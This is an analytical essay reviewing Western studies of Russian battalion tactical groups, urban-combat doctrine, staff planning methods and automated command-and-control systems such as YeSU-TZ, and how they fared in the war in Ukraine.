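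*Getting to Know the Russian Battalion Tactical Group*, which Grau and Bartles wrote for RUSI in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, is their fullest explanation of the battalion tactical group (BTG). Soviet commanders had experimented with combined-arms battalions for decades, and Russian regiments used them in Chechnya. The modern BTG solved a manning problem. Most Ground Forces units had only 70 to 90 percent of their soldiers. Many of those soldiers were one-year conscripts, and the law restricted their use in combat. A brigade could put its best equipment and its professional soldiers into two or three BTGs and keep them ready to deploy at once. These BTGs could handle a local war or an insurgency, or buy time in a larger war while the rest of the army mobilized.

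A typical BTG had 700 to 800 people. General Dmitriy Bulgakov, then Russia's senior logistics officer, had claimed that a battalion's support platoon could sustain it for up to six days. Grau and Bartles estimated from the number of trucks and the loads of fuel and ammunition that a BTG could last one to three days in combat. They also wrote that BTGs were unsuited to fighting alone in a war on the scale of the 2022 invasion. In such a war, they wrote, a BTG should fight as part of a brigade or division and take on the hardest tasks, such as seizing a river crossing ahead of the main force.

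Russia had planned for a short war. European Security & Defence's *The rise and fall of the Russian battalion tactical group concept* (2022) describes a plan to disrupt Ukraine's command, land troops deep in the country and send ground forces quickly through any remaining uncoordinated resistance. It describes a "disastrous performance" by the battalion tactical groups. In 2021, Takács listed the groups' main strengths as firepower, quick decisions and intelligence gathering. In *Describing the Major Features of the Russian Battalion Tactical Group*, Takács (2023) reexamined the groups in light of the fighting.

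Much of the early failure came from the plan and its execution. The attack described in the 2016 book begins with reconnaissance, a long bombardment and a battalion concentrated against a company. Under the plan, forces instead drove deep into the country on the assumption that its defenders were already in disarray. The failure of such a different operation is poor evidence that Grau and Bartles misread the manuals.

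Other weaknesses were part of the design, and a careful reader could have found them in the book. It describes a motorized rifle battalion as three companies of three platoons, each with three squads. In its example of an eight-man squad, two stay with the vehicle and six fight on foot. The squads of a full-strength battalion, or of a BTG built on it, would therefore have about 160 riflemen on foot. This is very few for clearing a town or holding a long road. Grau and Bartles also noted in 2016 that Russia was sending its professional soldiers to combat units and leaving many support jobs to conscripts. If conscripts can't deploy, a brigade going to war loses many of the people who supply and repair it.

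Grau and Bartles also made mistakes. In 2016 they doubted that Russia was using BTGs in eastern Ukraine for lack of complete brigades, because it regularly moved whole brigades long distances for exercises. But a brigade that can travel to an exercise may still lack enough deployable soldiers to fight. Their 2022 account of conscripts and half-ready formations supports the explanation they had doubted. That year they also guessed, from little more than media reports and a few captured maps, that Russia had probably intended from the start to use its BTGs within larger formations. The opening weeks of the war suggest that Russian planners had less foresight than that.

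Battersby and Boyer (2023), in *Russian Assault Groups' Evolution in Ukraine*, trace the move from the BTG, with all its troops in vehicles, to assault groups, which are generally smaller and rely more on infantry fighting on foot. The 2016 book had already listed the assault group as one of many jobs for a platoon or company, and noted that small units play a special role in attacking cities, but in Ukraine assault groups became a common way to attack. Grau and Bartles had expected Russia to revise the BTG after the fighting ended, but the army had to adapt during the war.

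### What Russian officers read about urban combat

The 2025 *Canadian Army Journal* article mostly summarizes "Combat in a City", the spring 2022 article in *Armeyskiy Sbornik*. Its Russian authors, Colonel A. Kondrashov and Lieutenant Colonel D. Tanenya, focus mainly on how the defender fights. They call the defender an "illegal armed formation", which Grau and Bartles take to mean Ukraine's territorial defense units and volunteers.

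In the Russian description, the defenders mine buildings two or three blocks deep and put four or five fighters in each building on the line of contact: three riflemen, a grenadier and a sniper. When an attack begins, they reinforce a building to as many as 20 fighters. Another 20 to 30 wait with pickup trucks and can arrive within three to five minutes. If the defenders can't hold a building, they withdraw to the next and blow up the first as the Russians enter it. They try to stay within 100 meters of the attackers, so that Russian aircraft and artillery risk hitting their own troops. A mortar crew fires no more than three rounds before moving. To limit what a hit can ignite, a tank may carry a single shell and very little fuel, and a motorcycle courier brings more.

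Much of this is practical advice about where an attacking unit should expect trouble. Grau and Bartles should have been more skeptical of the rest. They repeat, without comment, that a homemade bomb in a ten-liter gas cylinder can have a blast radius of up to two kilometers, which is not credible for a charge of that size. They also repeat the Russian terms "illegal" and "terrorist" for soldiers defending their own cities, though they make clear whom the terms refer to.

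They are more persuasive about where the lessons came from. The recommended ambush sites include gorges, canyons and mountain passes, which fit Chechnya or Afghanistan far better than Kharkiv or Mariupol. The defenders watch the approaches with hidden web cameras and post artillery observers on upper floors, but the summary never mentions drones.

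## Automated command and the speed of Russian decisions

A Russian battalion commander chooses from a set of rehearsed tactics, and so has fewer decisions to make than an American one. More of the remaining work is calculation. In October 2020 McDermott and Bartles published a study of automated command and control systems (ASUs), which could take over that calculation. ASUs are networked computers that collect battlefield data, support planning and send orders. McDermott and Bartles argued that these systems should speed up Russian planning more than NATO planning.

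McDermott wrote an earlier version of the study alone, with support from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. The comparison of American and Russian planning repeatedly cites Grau and Bartles's *The Russian Way of War*, so Bartles probably supplied most of that part.

### Two ways to plan a battle

"Military decision-making process" is the American term for the steps between receiving a mission and issuing orders. Russian officers use the term only for foreign armies, and their own procedure centers on preparing a battle order. McDermott and Bartles had to reconstruct that procedure without the current regulations, which are classified.

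| Stage | US Army | Russian Ground Forces |
|---|---|---|
| The mission arrives | The commander gives the staff guidance | The commander studies the situation personally |
| Finding a plan | The staff develops several courses of action | The commander picks a battle drill and adjusts it to the enemy and terrain |
| Checking it | The staff analyzes and compares the options | The staff calculates whether the plan is likely to succeed, and adjusts frontages, forces and supplies |
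| Choosing | The commander selects an option | The commander has already chosen |
| Issuing orders | The staff drafts the full plan for approval | The chief of staff prepares a map, which both he and the commander sign, with perhaps two or three pages of text |

A battle drill is a standard action that a unit has rehearsed so often that it needs little planning. After choosing one, the Russian commander must still decide which enemy units to destroy, in what order and with what weapons, where to make the main effort, and what the reserves, artillery and air defense will do. The commander then inspects the ground with senior subordinates while the staff and lower units work out their parts of the plan.

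Russian tactical staffs are small, and their members often command troops as well. In an American brigade organized this way, the staff's intelligence officer would also command the intelligence company. McDermott and Bartles compare the Russian method to a football team with a playbook. The team is poor at improvising an unfamiliar play, but it can run a familiar one almost as soon as someone calls it. They compare the American method to a head coach who asks the assistants for ideas after every play, chooses one and waits for them to write it up.

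The comparison is a little unfair to the US Army, which also has a faster process for when time is short. McDermott and Bartles mention it in a footnote and reply that the staff still develops the course of action. But they are right that a strong American staff can make up for a weak commander by offering several workable plans, while a Russian staff has much less chance to do so because the commander does the planning.

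They also report that Russian commanders tend to gather enough information before they start planning, while American commanders start planning as the information comes in. This evidence comes largely from Western officers who served alongside Russians in Balkan peacekeeping, so it is old and concerns a very different kind of operation. If the pattern still holds, it weakens the case for Russian speed, because commanders who plan quickly but start late may not act any sooner.

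McDermott and Bartles recommended that NATO units train against an opponent who plans in the Russian way. They wrote that US Army regulations then barred units from training against a specifically Russian enemy and required a composite one. Their recommendation is useful even if the computers never work, since the drills and the commander's role predate them.

### Nomograms and the correlation of forces

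Russian staffs have long used nomograms, printed diagrams of scales that let an officer find an answer with a ruler instead of calculating it. To find how long a march will take, an officer could lay the ruler across the speed on one scale and the distance on another, then read the time where it crosses a third. If the scales are logarithmic, this divides the distance by the speed, so 60 kilometers at 20 kilometers an hour gives three hours. Other nomograms give the ammunition needed for a bombardment, the number of truck trips needed to move a load, or the place where a column will meet the enemy's main force.

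The correlation of forces and means is a more ambitious calculation, because it compares the combat power of two sides. In a simple version, a planner multiplies the number of each weapon by a score for its quality, adds up each side's results and compares the totals. In an invented example, one side's 30 tanks, scored at 1.2 each, total 36, and the other side's 12 tanks, scored at 1.5 each, total 18, a ratio of two to one. Russian planners also adjust for training, morale, terrain, combat experience and whether a force is attacking or defending. They use the result to estimate the probability of success, the best line of attack and the likely rate of advance.

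Setting the scores is harder than doing the arithmetic, because a planner can count tanks but has to judge how much a tired crew or a surprise attack should change the total. A computer can speed up the calculation, but it doesn't improve those judgments.

An annex to the study shows how a machine might go further and compare whole plans. It translates a 2012 post by a Russian military blogger, dragon_first_ru, who imagines a battalion ordered to take a defended hill:

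1. The commander's objective and criteria go into the computer. The criteria might include speed, damage to the enemy, ammunition use and a limit on the battalion's own losses.
2. The program assumes a likely enemy action, in this case a stubborn defense, and takes account of the weather, the terrain and the battalion's condition.
3. It takes four possible attacks from the combat regulations, such as a flank attack or a night attack without artillery preparation.
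4. It scores each attack on every criterion, up to five points, and adds up the points.
5. It checks the winner against the limits. If the plan breaks one, someone has to change it and run the calculation again.

In the blogger's example, the attack with the highest total gets a zero for losses, meaning it would leave the battalion unable to fight. Its good scores elsewhere offset the zero in the total. The program therefore has to revise the plan, and may eventually determine that no available plan can take the hill.

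McDermott and Bartles introduce the post as the work of someone who thinks such a system feasible, which is a generous reading. The blogger explains how the method could work, but calls limiting the commander to a choice among the computer's options "futile and indeed harmful" at the tactical level. He or she argues that military science has no reliable numbers for most of the scores. Each option needs about 40 values, and the staff timetable allows a brigade only 35 minutes for this stage. Similar programs for higher headquarters had produced cautious, predictable plans. The blogger wanted computers to transmit orders and new information faster, and commanders to choose the tactics.

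### Why automation might help Russia more

McDermott and Bartles's argument depends on how much of each army's planning a computer can do. Russian units share a fixed set of tactics, and their staffs already rely on formulas. Software can store the tactics, run the formulas, test possible actions and send orders. American planning depends more on written assessments and discussion among staff officers, so the same software would save less time.

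This argument is sensible, but it applies only to tactics. McDermott and Bartles say that the General Staff treats each war as a special case and has no comparable procedure for planning large operations, so there is nothing at that level to computerize.

The study also cites figures from Grau and Bartles's book. By Russian estimates, the most advanced foreign armies need eight hours to produce a battle plan, and the Russian aim was to plan for a similar force in under six. Because these figures are an estimate and a goal, they don't show that Russian brigades actually planned faster.

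A brigade's operations section has five people and about 200 hours of routine staff work a week, enough to fill a 40-hour week for each of them. Planning supply and maintenance for a typical battle takes the section three hours, down from as much as a day. These figures help explain why Russian officers wanted better tools, but it is less clear how much faster the whole brigade would act. Faster calculations save little time if everyone is still waiting for reports about the enemy.

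McDermott and Bartles warn that commanders who expect full information may not know how to begin planning when an enemy has disrupted their communications, and that Russian strategic exercises did not seem to rehearse the problem. They also say that the two planning systems are different and that neither is simply better. In their summary, they go further and write that automated systems "significantly enhance" Russia's advantage in speed, although only part of the force had the equipment.

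### The systems Russia tried to build

Russia developed several ASUs for different parts of its forces. Andromeda-D was for the Airborne Forces. YeSU-TZ, the Unified System for Command and Control at the Tactical Level, was for the Ground Forces, from divisions and brigades down to squads. Akatsiya-M was for the headquarters above them, in 12 armies and four army corps. It was also supposed to connect those headquarters with naval, air and airborne units and with the National Defense Management Center in Moscow.

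Soldiers would enter reports on tablets or laptops, and drones and satellites would add information about the enemy. Commanders would then see both sides' positions on a shared map, along with their own losses, ammunition, fuel and troop morale. In principle, this would supply many of the numbers for the planning formulas. But a broken data link could leave a commander with a map of outdated positions.

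President Vladimir Putin ordered the development of YeSU-TZ in 2000. In tests in 2010, users found the displays too complicated, and officials admitted they were concerned about whether the system would survive in combat. The Kavkaz-2012 exercise exposed more than 200 faults, and the General Staff recommended canceling the contract, but Dmitry Rogozin, then a senior official overseeing the arms industry, won the manufacturer more time.

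Officials attributed 160 of those faults to human error, and the armed forces responded with more training. The officials may have been partly right, but users had already complained about the displays, so poor design probably caused some of the 160 faults.

Cost also slowed the program. Equipment for one brigade cost an estimated 8 billion rubles, or $123 million, and industry could supply three brigades a year. The services had separate systems that could not easily exchange information. McDermott and Bartles still saw real progress after the defense ministry judged tests at Kavkaz-2016 successful, and they expected sufficient integration between 2025 and 2030. The ministry was buying the system, so its judgment is weak evidence of how well the system would work under attack.

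### From calculation to artificial intelligence

McDermott had made a much stronger claim in 2019, in his Eurasia Daily Monitor article *Moscow Showcases Breakthrough in Automated Command and Control*. He wrote that a new battle-management system, the ISBU, put Russian command "beyond the existing capabilities" of NATO forces. Russia had tested it that September in the Tsentr-2019 exercise. According to the article, the ISBU used artificial intelligence and large amounts of data to produce several plans within seconds and rank them by what the commander considered most important, such as time, losses or supplies.

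This is close to the system the blogger had warned about. McDermott relied mainly on one report in *Izvestiya*, with comments from a military magazine editor and a telecommunications analyst. The editor, Viktor Murakhovsky, said the system's accuracy depended on its data and algorithms, which still needed work. The Eurasia Daily Monitor article shows what Russian officials wanted the ISBU to do, but it gives no results from the exercise and no comparable test of a NATO system, so it does not establish that Russia had overtaken NATO.

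"Automated" can mean several things here. Automated calculation, such as working out fuel use or the correlation of forces, can follow fixed rules without AI. AI decision support interprets data, forecasts events or recommends plans, but a commander still decides. An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without a person approving the attack. Most of the 2020 study concerns calculation and the movement of information. Some of the planned functions it describes, such as testing courses of action, are closer to decision support, but its "algorithms" are mainly fixed planning procedures.

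CSIS found in 2026 that, under Russian doctrine, AI should support commanders by helping interpret sensor data and offering forecasts or recommendations, while commanders keep formal responsibility. The Russian military rates its image and audio processing at six to nine on a nine-level scale of technical readiness, but its language processing at only one to three. The low language rating does not disprove the ISBU claim, because a program can rank plans from numerical data without reading text. But orders and reports contain a lot of text, so weak language processing limits how much of a headquarters' work AI can take over.

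Bartles discussed robots separately in *Factors Influencing Russian Force Modernization*, a May 2018 workshop paper included in *Current Russian Military Affairs*, a collection edited by Deni (2018). He wrote that Russia was adding automatic loaders, unmanned turrets and computerized steering to existing vehicles instead of designing robotic vehicles from scratch. This would reduce crews gradually and might eventually remove them from some vehicles. A vehicle without a crew can still have a remote operator, so the plan does not necessarily mean autonomous weapons. Bartles describes Russia's efforts without arguing for or against letting machines choose targets.

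Bartles thought that Russia developed ground vehicles faster than the United States did. Most major ones apparently took about five to ten years to go from the start of design to serial production, if the first prototype was viable. But Putin had recently favored putting better munitions on modestly priced vehicles and aircraft, which would slow the most advanced designs. Bartles wrote that it remained to be seen whether Russia could field a fully modernized military.

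### What happened in Ukraine

The larger argument required a dependable network connecting everyone, but CSIS's account of the war shows that Russia had not built one. CSIS describes a program called the Unified Tactical-Level Control System, apparently another translation of YeSU-TZ, which reportedly entered production by 2018. Reports from the field described unreliable data links, uneven integration between units and poor resistance to jamming and other electronic warfare. CSIS does not say how many units had the system or how long they took to plan with it, so its account doesn't show whether automation shortened planning where the equipment worked.

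McDermott and Bartles had foreseen some of this, reporting the delays, the incompatible systems and the old worry about survival in combat. But they were too confident about communications. Another annex says that the Ground Forces' once unreliable radios were much improved and that newer models would ensure "resilient and secure communications capabilities". The annex draws heavily on the Russian military press, which had good reason to describe new equipment favorably.

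The study also says there was "almost no possibility" that the General Staff would use battalion tactical groups to assemble forces for a large war, as it had in southeastern Ukraine. But those groups were prominent in the 2022 invasion, perhaps because Russian leaders did not think they were starting a large war. Even so, NATO could not tell from Russia's doctrine for large wars how the invasion would begin.

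By 2026, according to CSIS, Russia had shifted its priority from a single comprehensive command system to smaller programs for particular battlefield tasks. Civilian engineers and volunteers developed many of these programs. One of the programs, Glaz/Groza, turns drone video into target data for artillery and helps correct the fire. CSIS says Glaz/Groza cut the time between finding a target and hitting it from hours to minutes.

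That is a large gain in speed, but the 2020 study focuses on a different task. Glaz/Groza helps a unit hit a target it has found. It does not help a brigade commander decide where to attack, what to hold in reserve or how to supply the force for the next three days. An army can therefore become very fast at hitting targets while still making these decisions slowly.

Bartles's 2018 paper, which emphasized finding targets and passing them quickly to the guns, was closer to what happened. He described Strelets, a system connecting sensors, commanders and weapons, and wrote that Russia preferred drones that could direct cheap artillery for a long time over drones that fired a missile or two and returned to base.

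CSIS blames the failure of the larger project more on organization than on technology. State institutes were better at building missiles and other hardware than software, and they often began work without complete information about what users needed. Some of that information still came from paper questionnaires. McDermott and Bartles had likewise traced the main design problems in YeSU-TZ to poor coordination among commanders, the defense ministry and industry.

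In the foreword to McDermott's 2022 book, Bartles argued that critics should not judge Russian modernization "solely through a Western lens", because Russia and the United States were pursuing different aims. The publisher also printed the passage on the back cover as an endorsement. The standard is fair, but YeSU-TZ fell short of Russia's own aims too. Russian leaders wanted a working tactical network and spent about two decades trying to get one.

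Bartles expected a later study to find that Russia had met some of its modernization goals, failed at others and left many unfinished. He called the Russian military "a thinking and adaptable organization" and thought the General Staff had almost certainly begun making changes during the first weeks of the war. The move toward smaller programs supports that view.

Russia has not entirely given up on connecting its forces. In August 2025, Defense Minister Andrei Belousov announced Svod, a system to give tactical units a shared picture of the battlefield. The ministry planned field trials that autumn and wider production afterward. CSIS could not tell whether Svod was a new design or a reworking of earlier projects.
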